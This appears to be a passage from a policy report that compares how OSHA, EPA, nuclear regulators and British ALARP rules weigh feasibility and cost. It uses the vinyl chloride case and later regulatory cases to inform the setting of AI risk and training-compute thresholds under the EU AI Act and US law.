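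OSHA's construction advisory committee supported only some of the plans, according to *14 OSHA Rulemaking Records Reopen After Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2026), from AIHA, the industrial hygienists' professional association. The committee supported relying on the general respirator standard to determine when workers need respirators for nine substances, including cadmium and butadiene, but opposed the changes for four others, including vinyl chloride. It also asked OSHA to keep the cadmium standard's requirement for high-efficiency filters.

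OSHA held hearings in August 2026, and the comment period closed in October. That month a group of lawmakers asked the agency to reconsider, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Lawmakers Urge OSHA to Reconsider Respiratory Protection Changes* (2026). The rules were still not final in early December. The United Electrical Workers union (UE) warns in *Respiratory Protections for Workers Under Threat* (2026) that OSHA could put them into effect in 2027.

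The limits stay the same, but the changes could affect how well they protect workers. In the dustiest cadmium processes, the air may contain up to ten times the legal limit, and respirators have to reduce workers' exposure to that limit. Loosening the respirator provisions for these processes could increase the amount of cadmium workers inhale.

The plan to drop medical evaluations is also in tension with OSHA's reasons for leaving respirators out of its feasibility analysis. In 2007 the government told the Third Circuit that respirators can be especially hazardous for people with heart or lung disease. In 2025 OSHA provisionally concluded that there was too little evidence that wearing the two lighter types without a prior evaluation leads to unavoidable harm (AIHA 2025). The United Auto Workers disputes this, because many of its members work 12-hour shifts in high heat. If OSHA is right,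 one of its reasons for not counting those respirators when it sets a limit is weaker.

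## The vinyl chloride limit of 1974: predicted and actual compliance

OSHA never required 1 µg/m³ for chromium, so nobody found out whether industry could have met it. For vinyl chloride, OSHA imposed a limit that its own consultant considered infeasible, and the results show how accurate the forecasts were.

Vinyl chloride is a gas that chemical plants turn into polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic in pipes, flooring and cable insulation. In 1974 about 1,500 American workers made the gas and 5,000 turned it into PVC resin. Hundreds of thousands more made products from the resin and breathed the leftover gas it released when heated.

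### The deaths and the 1 ppm limit

Until 1974 the legal limit was 500 ppm. Retired Supreme Court Justice Tom Clark (1975), in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, listed the warnings that manufacturers had ignored. In 1949 a Soviet study found liver damage in 15 of 45 vinyl chloride workers. Dow Chemical recommended 50 ppm in 1961, but the industry kept to 500. By January 1973 manufacturers knew of European experiments in which rats developed liver and kidney tumors at 250 ppm, but did not tell NIOSH until July.

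In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that develops in no more than 20 to 30 people a year. By October, OSHA knew of at least 13 confirmed cases among vinyl chloride workers.

OSHA issued an emergency ceiling of 50 ppm in April. Ten days later it learned that two of 200 mice breathing 50 ppm in an industry-sponsored study had developed the same cancer. No expert could name a safe level, so the health evidence supported keeping exposure as low as possible rather than any particular limit. In May, OSHA therefore proposed to allow "no detectable level", measured by a method sensitive to 1 ppm. The final rule, OSHA's *Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours, with a 15-minute ceiling of 5 ppm.

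### Forecasts that plants could not comply

Almost everyone agreed that the firms making PVC products, which employed well over 95% of the exposed workers, could meet the limit. The dispute was about the plants that made vinyl chloride gas and PVC resin.

The Society of the Plastics Industry, the manufacturers' trade association, proposed an average of 10 ppm for resin plants, to take effect in October 1976. A vice president of Tenneco, a large producer, testified that reaching even five times the proposed limit would take two to three years and cost at least $10 million (Rolman 1974, *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High*, Washington Post).

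Foster D. Snell, an independent consultant hired by OSHA, concluded that engineering controls became uncertain or infeasible below an average of 2 to 5 ppm in plants making vinyl chloride, and below 10 to 15 ppm in resin plants. It expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise by about 4% if the limit were 2 to 5 ppm, but by about 72% at the "no detectable" level.

Snell had gathered its information mainly by visiting plants and talking to the industry, so its forecast depended heavily on what the regulated firms did and told it. Some firms were already changing quickly. Goodrich, for example, had cut average exposure in several resin plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm between early 1974 and the summer hearings, which was within the lowest range Snell expected engineering to achieve.

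OSHA rejected the consultant's conclusion. No manufacturer had yet installed all the available controls, so the agency called every forecast of the lowest feasible level, including those from unions, "essentially conjectural". It conceded that plants would not soon reach 1 ppm in every job, but it believed they would eventually reach it in most jobs most of the time. This was also a guess, since exposure in Goodrich's improved plants was still about 12 times the limit.

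### The Second Circuit's ruling

The manufacturers challenged the rule, and the Second Circuit appeals court rejected their petitions in January 1975. Clark, who wrote the opinion, thought the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". They had made similar predictions about the 50 ppm emergency limit and then made vast improvements within weeks. He wrote that OSHA "is not restricted by the status quo". It may set technology-forcing limits, which require firms to improve existing technology or develop new technology.

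Clark also concluded that plants could definitely reach the limit by combining engineering controls with respirators, which workers had to wear wherever the controls fell short. The court could therefore uphold the rule without deciding whether engineering alone could achieve 1 ppm. The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* remarked that the court treated feasibility "almost cursorily". Three decades later, OSHA declined to count respirators in this way when it judged whether a stricter chromium limit was feasible.

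### How the plants complied

The industry fully complied within about 18 months, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. On that timetable, plants met the 1 ppm limit about six months before the date by which the industry had offered to reach 10 ppm.

OSHA had expected most of the changes: plants sealed leaks, improved ventilation, modified their reactors and automated more of the work. It had not foreseen a new "stripping" process, which removes leftover vinyl chloride from the resin. Companies were using it commercially within a year of the rule.

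Cleaning the reactors had been one of the most dangerous jobs. Workers climbed inside and chipped residue off the walls, though machines and high-pressure water could already do this in 1974. The new production methods largely ended cleaning by hand. They also raised productivity, and the firms that had developed them earned license fees from competitors. Until the spring of 1976, plants could run at up to 25 ppm without requiring respirators. As that deadline approached, the trade article *PVC makers move to mop up monomer emissions* reported that producers were trying to comply mainly through production improvements.

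Some of the spending probably paid for itself, because sealing leaks saved gas that plants could turn into resin. The Tenneco executive had testified that the industry was losing 5% of its product because airtight connections were so hard to engineer.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that compliance raised the industry's costs and reduced its production capacity, but both effects were modest and there was little evidence of financial strain. Union Carbide later petitioned OSHA to amend the standard and remove what it called "unnecessary and costly restrictions".

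### Where the cost figures come from

OSHA published no cost estimate of its own. The most credible forecast, from its consultant, was around $1 billion in 1974 dollars, including new equipment, replacement of lost capacity and extra operating expenses. In a survey after the rule took effect, companies reported spending between $228 million and $278 million, about a quarter of the forecast. These figures are self-reported, but firms that had fought the rule had little reason to understate its cost.

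A far larger forecast also circulates, of losses of $65 billion to $90 billion a year and 1.7 million to 2.2 million jobs. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little produced it for the plastics industry. *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, a trade magazine report from August 1974, gives its assumptions: every PVC resin plant in the country would shut down immediately, and customers could find few substitutes within a year. The forecast was not an estimate of the cost of compliance, so comparing it with the much smaller actual cost is misleading.

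Arthur D. Little used an input-output model, which traces how the loss of one industry's product reduces output in the industries that buy it. Such models produce huge estimates of losses whenever a basic material disappears. For example, the firm's *United States petrochemical industry impact analysis* estimated that a 15% fall in the output of organic chemicals would eliminate 1.6 million to 1.8 million jobs and $65 billion to $70 billion of production a year.

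The industry used the shutdown figures to oppose the rule, and a union leader called them "blackmail". The Labor Department disputed that the rule would end production, as Rolman reported, though it admitted that some marginal firms might be in danger. It was misleading to assume that the limit would close every plant. The fair comparison is between the consultant's $1 billion estimate and the roughly $250 million that companies spent.

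### The 1995 review of eight rules

The Office of Technology Assessment compared OSHA's forecasts with the outcomes for five health rules and three safety rules. It relied on published studies for vinyl chloride, cotton dust and ethylene oxide, and commissioned new research on the other five. For some rules, it examined only one of the affected industries. Figures for the lead rule below are in 1992 dollars, and the others are in dollars from around the time of each rule.

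| Rule | Industry examined | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | Vinyl chloride and PVC plants | $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust, 1978 | Textile mills | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Lead, 1978 | Secondary smelters | $150 million in capital | At most $20 million, without meeting the limit |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 | Hospitals | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat higher than forecast |
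| Formaldehyde, 1987 | Metal foundries | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year |
| Grain handling, 1987 | Grain elevators and mills | $41–69 million a year | Too little data |
| Mechanical power presses, 1988 | Manufacturing | $49–77 million a year | Almost no firm adopted the optional technology |
| Powered platforms, 1989 | High-rise building maintenance | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

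Compliance cost clearly less than forecast for three of the eight rules: vinyl chloride, cotton dust and formaldehyde. Hospitals spent somewhat more than forecast on controlling ethylene oxide, a gas they use to sterilize equipment, partly because many chose to reduce exposure well below the legal limit. The platform rule saved less than expected, mainly because developers built fewer high-rises.

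The Office of Technology Assessment attributes much of the overestimation to OSHA's need for evidence that it can defend in court. The agency usually bases its estimates on proven conventional equipment, while firms can look for cheaper methods. For formaldehyde, OSHA assumed that foundries would install ventilation and enclosures, but most switched to low-formaldehyde resins that were already on the market. Textile mills controlled cotton dust at low cost by replacing old machinery with faster, cleaner equipment, but this was only partly a response to the limit, because foreign competition was already pushing them to modernize.

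OSHA also erred in the other direction, as the few foundries that installed ventilation paid much more than it had estimated. The review concludes that it is hard to tell in advance whether OSHA's estimates will be too high or too low overall.

Eight rules are also too few to establish a general bias, and the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. It argued that they included an unusually large share of rules that people had expected to be costly and difficult, which strengthened its finding that OSHA's rules were generally workable. But this selection weakens the sample as evidence about the accuracy of cost forecasts, because alarming forecasts are the most likely to have been too high. Vinyl chloride and cotton dust were already "classic cases" when the review included them.

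### The lead smelters

Compliance proved harder than predicted for secondary smelters, which recover lead from scrap such as old batteries. In 1978 OSHA cut the lead limit from 200 to 50 µg/m³ and gave these smelters five years to comply. Most could probably have reached 100 with conventional controls. OSHA counted on them to reach 50 by rebuilding plants and using new technology, especially the firm Bergsoe's smelting process. The D.C. Circuit upheld OSHA's finding that the limit was feasible in the Lead case.

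The new technology never spread, and the only American secondary smelter using the Bergsoe process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. By 1994 most plants still exceeded even the old limit of 200 and relied mainly on respirators, protective clothing and hygiene. Spending was far below the forecast because the smelters had not installed most of the required controls, so this case does not count as another overestimate.

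OSHA was partly unlucky, since the price of lead fell sharply after 1979 and environmental rules added to the smelters' costs. OSHA also enforced the requirement for engineering controls leniently. Lead levels in workers' blood still fell markedly because of hygiene, respirators and lower levels of lead in the environment. But the case shows that a binding limit does not always produce the technology needed to meet it, even when a court has found the limit feasible.

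### Findings of infeasibility are forecasts

The review judged that OSHA's findings of technological feasibility were correct for seven of the eight rules, and its findings of economic feasibility for six. Findings of infeasibility are harder to check, because when a regulator accepts one, firms do not have to try to meet the limit. But the eight rules do offer evidence on three such findings.

The consultant's finding on vinyl chloride proved wrong within 18 months. OSHA's finding on ethylene oxide was correct when made but soon went out of date. NIOSH had recommended 0.1 ppm, but OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm in 1984 because nobody could reliably measure much lower concentrations. By 1986 or 1987, NIOSH scientists and others had demonstrated methods for doing so. OSHA's rejection of a 100 µg/m³ cotton dust limit for yarn mills held up longer. Researchers who looked again several years later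 found no new controls that would have made that level widely achievable.

A regulator should therefore treat a claim of infeasibility as a forecast to check again later. It should also ask how much of the evidence comes from the firms it is about to regulate, and whether those firms have had any reason yet to look for a solution. But it should not assume that a solution will appear. Vinyl chloride was a favorable case because a few large companies ran the plants, some of the remedies already existed, and the leaks wasted a product the companies could sell.

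OSHA also had a fallback for vinyl chloride. If engineering controls had failed to meet the limit, respirators would still have protected the workers while the plants kept running. A government that set an AI threshold expecting developers to invent better safeguards would have to decide beforehand what developers must do if they did not succeed.

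## Limits that exclude or confine cost: clean air, toxic chemicals and nuclear power

Feasibility helps determine where OSHA sets an exposure limit. Legislators have given other regulators different instructions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must ignore cost when it sets air quality standards. For toxic chemicals, it ignores cost when judging the risk but considers cost when choosing a remedy. Nuclear regulators in the US and Britain require a basic level of safety regardless of cost and weigh costs only for improvements beyond that level.

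### Clean air standards

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national standards for pollutants such as ozone and soot in outdoor air. The standards must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 EPA revised its standards for ozone and particulate matter. Businesses and three states challenged them, arguing among other things that EPA should have considered cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that argument.

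In the main opinion, Justice Scalia set out the procedure the Act requires. EPA identifies the highest concentration of a pollutant that public health can tolerate, lowers it to provide a margin of safety, and sets the standard there. The challengers objected that an expensive standard could itself damage health, for example by closing whole industries and impoverishing the people who depend on them. Scalia called this "unquestionably true" but said Congress had known it and had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act. He added that proof that EPA was secretly considering costs would be grounds for striking down the standard.

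Governments can consider cost when they put the standards into effect. Each state writes a plan that determines which polluters must cut their emissions, and it can choose the cheapest methods. A company that cannot comply can ask the state for an exemption. EPA may also consider the feasibility of pollution controls when it sets deadlines. Under the Act's general provisions, it can give an area up to ten years to meet a standard, starting from the date it classifies the area as failing, plus two one-year extensions. Congress can allow more time, as it did for steelmakers in 1981.

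Under this system, cost affects how soon people get clean air but not how clean air is defined. This makes the remaining danger easier to see than under OSHA's system. A city that misses the ozone standard is officially in violation, while a plating shop that meets OSHA's chromium limit is in compliance, even though OSHA expects some of the shop's workers to die of lung cancer.

EPA can leave cost out of an air quality standard partly because the standard sets a goal for a region, which a state plan then turns into duties for particular polluters. An OSHA limit binds each employer directly, as would a rule that stopped an AI developer from releasing a model. A government that wanted to set AI thresholds on safety evidence alone would therefore need some counterpart to the state plan to settle how quickly developers must comply and what they may do in the meantime.

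### Pollutants with no safe level

The best-known objection to this approach is that some pollutants do some harm at any concentration above zero. If no level is safe and cost is irrelevant, EPA has no clear reason to set a limit above zero. The challengers said that ozone and particulate matter were both such pollutants. The D.C. Circuit had agreed that EPA lacked a principle for deciding "how much is too much".

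The Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision. Scalia read "requisite" to mean "sufficient, but not more than necessary", and held that Congress did not have to give EPA a more exact criterion. The Court thus upheld the law as constitutional but did not explain how EPA should choose among levels that all do some harm.

Justice Breyer argued in a separate opinion that the Act does not require a world free of all risk. In his view, EPA can consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how uncertain the estimates are, and how much risk the public ordinarily tolerates in that setting. For example, people call football equipment safe even though it carries risks they would never accept in drinking water. EPA can also consider whether a standard would damage health in other ways. Ozone near the ground may help block the radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so reducing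 it could lead to more of both.

Breyer thought this discretion was enough to keep EPA from ruining industry. But the risks people tolerate depend partly on what they would have to give up to avoid them. They accept the injuries in football because they enjoy the game. If EPA follows public tolerance, cost can influence the standard indirectly, but EPA cannot openly discuss how much it should. Resources' *Clean Air*, a commentary on the ruling, objects more directly to excluding cost, asking how disproportionate a burden Americans are willing to bear for the belief that clean air is priceless.

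Breyer also gave a practical reason for leaving cost out. Congress wanted to force companies to develop new technology, and nobody can reliably estimate the cost of technology that does not yet exist. In 1970, opponents of a 90% cut in car emissions warned that it could put the industry out of business. Manufacturers then developed the catalytic converter, which helped cut emissions substantially without ruining the industry. The vinyl chloride forecasts were wrong in much the same way, though companies do not always succeed in developing the new technology, as happened with the lead smelters.

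In 2024, EPA lowered its annual average standard for fine soot from 12 µg/m³ to the current 9. Republican-led states and business groups challenged the change, and the Trump administration asked the D.C. Circuit to vacate it. The court rejected both the challenge and the request in June 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*. An administration cannot lawfully relax an air standard just because it considers the standard too expensive, whereas OSHA must reconsider feasibility whenever it revises a limit.

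### Toxic chemicals: judging the risk before the cost

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers industrial chemicals, including many that OSHA also regulates. The 1976 version required EPA to weigh costs and choose the least burdensome adequate remedy. In 1991 a court relied on those requirements to overturn most of EPA's ban on asbestos products. Congress rewrote the law in 2016 to separate the judgment about risk from the choice of remedy.

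EPA now decides whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk" without considering cost. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), for example, EPA found in May 2026 that 1,2-dichloroethane, the main raw material for vinyl chloride, presents an unreasonable risk in 15 of its uses. EPA must now write a rule to address the risk, which comes from workplace exposure.

Such a rule must restrict the chemical enough to remove the unreasonable risk. EPA considers economic effects when it chooses among bans, exposure limits and other measures, and when it sets deadlines. It can also grant temporary exemptions. *Trichloroethylene (TCE); Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), EPA's rule on a solvent used to degrease metal, exempts critical uses for which no safer alternative is technically and economically feasible. Feasibility can therefore justify giving a particular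 use more time, whereas under OSHA's approach it can raise the limit for everyone.

EPA's limits for two solvents are much lower than OSHA's. The figures below are eight-hour averages from two reports by AIHA (2025), the industrial hygienists' association.

| Chemical | EPA limit | OSHA limit | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methylene chloride | 2 ppm | 25 ppm | A court struck down EPA's rule in September |
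| Trichloroethylene | 0.2 ppm, as an interim limit | 100 ppm | EPA postponed the workplace conditions for exempted uses in May |

OSHA's trichloroethylene limit is 500 times EPA's, mostly because OSHA's limit dates from its original list of 1971 and because of the way EPA assesses health risks. Feasibility explains little of the difference, since ACGIH ignores feasibility and still recommends 10 ppm, which is 50 times EPA's limit.

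Methylene chloride is a better comparison, because OSHA set its 25 ppm limit in 1997 in a comprehensive standard that had to pass the feasibility tests. That limit is 12.5 times EPA's. But EPA had 27 more years of evidence and applied a different legal test of risk, so feasibility cannot explain the whole gap.

Trichloroethylene also shows a practical problem with setting a limit from health evidence alone. EPA originally proposed 0.0011 ppm, to prevent harm to the developing fetus. As AIHA noted, EPA acknowledged in the final rule that this was far below what available methods could detect. The interim limit of 0.2 ppm is about 180 times higher. EPA could accept the higher limit more easily because it was phasing the chemical out, so the limit would apply only until each use ended. A regulator that bans a chemical doesn't have to set a safe concentration, but this works only for uses that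 society can give up.

### The solvent rules in 2026

EPA's 2024 methylene chloride rule banned 40 of 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. The Fifth Circuit appeals court vacated it on September 15, 2026, siding with industry challengers and rejecting a petition from the environmental group Sierra Club. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), companies no longer have to follow the rule's bans or exposure limits. The court also threw out EPA's finding of unreasonable risk, so EPA cannot write a milder rule based on that finding (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). Hitchcock (2026) objects in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger* that the ruling exposes workers and consumers to a chemical linked to cancer, brain damage and death.

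Much of the trichloroethylene rule took effect in 2025, but EPA repeatedly postponed the workplace conditions for exempted uses, such as making the porous sheets that separate the plates in batteries. In May 2026 it extended the postponement until the Third Circuit finishes reviewing the rule, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026). Manufacturers who qualify for an exemption can therefore keep using the solvent without the conditions meant to protect workers during the exemption. EPA has also told the court that it intends to reconsider the rule.

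In both cases, EPA set a limit far below OSHA's, but workers have so far received little of the intended protection. OSHA's 25 ppm limit is again the main federal limit on workplace exposure to methylene chloride. These two disputes do not show that judging risk separately from cost is unworkable, because EPA's willingness to enforce its own rules changed with the administration, and courts have struck down OSHA limits too. But a stricter method of setting limits protects people only if the regulator can defend the resulting limit in court and is willing to enforce it.

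### Adequate protection in US nuclear regulation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants under the Atomic Energy Act, which requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In 1985 it adopted a rule on "backfits", changes it orders at plants it has already licensed. The rule generally required the benefits of a backfit to justify its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that this would let the NRC weigh cost against the basic safety the law guarantees.

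The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). It held that the NRC must ensure adequate protection regardless of cost, but may consider cost when deciding whether to require more. The NRC rewrote the rule accordingly, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989. A backfit that goes beyond adequate protection must now increase safety substantially, and the improvement must justify the cost. To compare the two, the NRC assigns a dollar value to radiation exposure, which it raised in 2022 from $2,000 to $5,200 per person-rem, a unit of the total dose to a population.

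Under the nuclear rules, a plant that cannot provide adequate protection has to close, however much its owners would lose. OSHA has no similar minimum, so work can continue even where the lowest feasible limit leaves a significant risk.

The weak point is that neither Congress nor the NRC has defined "adequate protection" in numbers, and the NRC decides it case by case. The NRC does have numerical safety goals, such as that accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' risk of accidental death. But as Koessler and colleagues point out, it uses such goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety measures.

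The NRC's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan shows that a regulator that can decide what counts as adequate protection also decides when cost matters. In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to keep portable emergency equipment so that they could cool their reactors if they lost power. It treated the measure as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to justify the cost. Its staff also recommended filters on the emergency vents of certain reactors, to trap radioactive material during a severe accident. They classed the filters as an improvement beyond adequate protection, which meant the cost had to be justified, and in 2015 the commissioners declined to require them. The NRC may have been right about both measures.

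US regulation has long assumed that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk in proportion to its size, and has required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both policies and to consider adopting fixed limits instead. With a fixed limit, operators would know how far they had to reduce doses, but they would have less reason to reduce them further, even when doing so was cheap.

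### Britain's two lines

British regulators put numbers on both the minimum level of safety and the point where the duty to improve largely ends. In the nuclear industry, they consider a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, the risk must be ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), which means the operator may refuse a further safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

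Suppose a plant exposes each of 500 neighbors to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000. That is an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A new safety system would halve the risk for the plant's remaining 40 years, preventing 0.2 deaths on average. If the regulator values each prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the system only if it cost less than £400,000. Under ALARP, the operator may have to spend several times as much. If the regulator treats anything over three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the operator must buy a system that costs £1 million but may refuse one that costs £1.5 million. With a factor of ten, the limit rises to £4 million. British regulators have not fixed a single factor, but their guidance calls for a larger one when the risk is greater. If the starting risk were above 1 in 10,000, the operator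 would have to reduce it below that level at any cost or stop.

OSHA would consider only whether the industry could install and afford the system. A profitable industry might have to spend £10 million to save the same 0.2 lives, while a struggling one might not have to make a £300,000 improvement. Under ALARP, the required spending depends mainly on the danger.

Spreading OSHA's risk figures evenly over a working life makes them comparable with Britain's annual figures, although cancer deaths mostly come late. OSHA's benchmark of one death per 1,000 workers over 45 years averages about 1 in 45,000 a year, which is between the two British lines. The risk remaining at the chromium limit averages between 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 1,000 a year, above the British line for the public. For workers, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's counterpart to OSHA, uses a higher line of 1 in 1,000 a year,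 which equals the upper estimate for chromium.

A two-line system therefore does not guarantee a stricter outcome than OSHA's, because a regulator that sets the upper line high will permit a large risk. But under such a system, chromium employers would still have had to consider every further measure whose cost was not grossly disproportionate. OSHA's uniform limit did not require this of the industries that could have gone below 5 µg/m³.

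Koessler and colleagues report that ALARP is often criticized as vague, and for encouraging harmful risk aversion and stifling innovation. Britain's nuclear industry has revived these complaints. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-appointed review, concluded that regulation had become too risk-averse and called for the principle to be applied more proportionately. An operator that wants to leave out a safety measure has to show that the measure would be grossly disproportionate, and it may find installing the measure easier than arguing against it.

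### Mitigation costs in AI risk thresholds

For AI, Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to account for the money, time and effort needed to reduce a risk. A regulator can set a less strict risk threshold when safety measures are expensive. This resembles OSHA's approach, because the cost of compliance changes the limit itself. Or the regulator can set two thresholds, as in Britain, so that cost has no effect on the upper one.

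The three researchers leave open where to draw the lines. Regulators in other industries have looked at the risks people accept in everyday life, copied figures from each other or, more rarely, done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Copying may not work for AI, because AI's benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Cost-benefit analysis is also difficult. Maritime regulators, for instance, used aviation revenues as a measure of benefit when estimating how much benefit justifies a given risk of death. Company revenues would miss many of the benefits of AI, such as scientific advances.

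The estimates of harm, benefit and mitigation cost will all be very uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety where the harm would be more serious or harder to reverse. They also think regulators should ideally set the thresholds, because companies do not bear all of the harm.

The two-line design has the advantage of making explicit which risks no saving can justify. Its drawback for AI is that both lines are levels of risk, which nobody can yet estimate reliably. A regulator could instead set the lines at levels of capability. A developer could not release a model above the upper threshold without specified safeguards, whatever they cost. For a model above the lower threshold, it would have to adopt every safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The regulator would still need a rough estimate of the risk to set the thresholds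 and judge disproportion, but it would not need a new estimate of the probability of disaster for every model.

### "As far as technically feasible" in the EU AI Act

European legislators faced this question when they wrote Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which sets risk-management rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that affect people's access to jobs, education or essential services. The European Commission's 2021 draft required developers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) that this was unworkable because a developer can always add one more safeguard.

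They based their case on medical devices, for which European law used the same phrase. The standard for managing device risks had treated the phrase much like ALARP, but the Commission objected in 2010, and the standard-setters then ruled out economic considerations. The organizations that certify devices reported that they no longer knew at what point manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep considering cost but to put the analysis in a separate document. When a rule officially excludes cost, companies can still take it into account in ways that are harder for the regulator to examine.

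In practice, certifiers accepted the "state of the art" as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible, but the term often meant little more than current good practice in the industry. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for AI, with the largest companies setting the standard. They noted that Google said in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted so that it could keep up with OpenAI. OSHA has a similar problem when it infers feasibility from what firms already do, but its limit does not change if the firms later become less careful.

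The European Parliament instead proposed "as far as technically feasible", along with several references to reasonableness and proportionality. The two researchers preferred this version but warned that the phrase alone could still require any measure engineers can build, so it would have to be read together with those references.

They suggested ALARP as a compromise. Risk managers already understand it, and it takes cost into account while favoring safety. Because it can require costs more out of proportion to the safety benefit as the danger grows, they thought it well suited to AI, which poses some very unlikely but very grave risks. They conceded that such judgments depend on values, and that companies have an interest in resolving doubts in favor of lower costs. They therefore wanted the decisions to be guided by public regulators, with advice from the people affected, and not left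 to technical standards bodies.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, does not use ALARP. Article 9(5) requires developers to eliminate or reduce identified risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". They must also control the risks they cannot eliminate, inform the organizations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9(3) limits all these duties to risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information.

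The legislators thus adopted Parliament's phrase about feasibility but not its proposal that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable. Developers can cite the word "reasonably" in Article 9(3), which came from the governments' draft, as grounds for considering cost. The article does not specify how much weight cost should have and contains nothing like the gross disproportion test.

Article 9 is nevertheless stricter than OSHA's feasibility standard in one respect. A developer that has done everything technically feasible must still keep the system off the market if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OSHA's chromium rule had no such test. But Article 9 does not specify who judges the remaining risk, and for many high-risk systems the developer certifies its own compliance, so the company that would lose the sale may also decide whether the risk is acceptable.

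The article does not govern frontier models as such. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". For those models, Article 56 calls for codes of practice with risk-management measures that are proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. This wording also does not specify how much a developer must spend on safety.

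## Training-compute thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply by default to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much computation. Both thresholds were designed to trigger requirements. Several groups of researchers instead want an international ceiling on training compute, and their proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

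### The thresholds in European and American law

Under both the Act and the order, developers of models above the threshold faced additional reporting and closer scrutiny.

The European regulator can depart from the default threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, explains that Annex XIII of the Act lists other measures the regulator may consider. They include a model's number of parameters, the size of its training data, its energy use, its results on capability tests and its reach, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the regulator to a risky model below the threshold.

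The European Commission can change the EU's training-compute threshold through a delegated act, without Parliament's full approval (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*). OSHA, by contrast, has to show a significant risk, establish feasibility and defend its evidence in court to change one exposure limit. The American compute threshold was too easy to remove, because it rested on an executive order that a new president revoked.

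California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The state's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act use thresholds for training compute, and SB 53 also has a threshold for the company's revenue.

### Where the numbers fall

Legislators have used training compute as a stand-in for some mixture of capability, misuse and wider harm, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Nobody knew how much compute a dangerous model requires, so legislators could not have calculated the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations from an estimate of harm. The thresholds are easier to understand in relation to the compute used to train the largest models of the time.

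*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts possible thresholds by where they fall relative to the frontier of early 2025. It places 10^26 FLOP above the frontier, where models may have new abilities that are hard to predict, and 10^25 at the frontier, where models may already be dangerous. It places 10^24 below the frontier, which would be the most cautious choice but might burden developers unnecessarily. A legislator choosing among these thresholds is mostly deciding how many existing developers to cover.

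A 2025 American export-control framework also set requirements for models above 10^26 FLOP. Its aim was to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI, yet it used the same figure as an order concerned with safety. This is further evidence that the figure marks the frontier rather than a particular level of danger.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) estimated the cost of training a model at each of the two thresholds. He divided the number of operations by the realistic speed of a chip, multiplied the resulting chip-hours by an hourly price, and added 50% for bugs and failed runs. Training with 10^25 FLOP came to about $10 million, and with 10^26 FLOP to about $104 million. He thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, while many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French developer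 Mistral. He therefore predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected when drafting the law.

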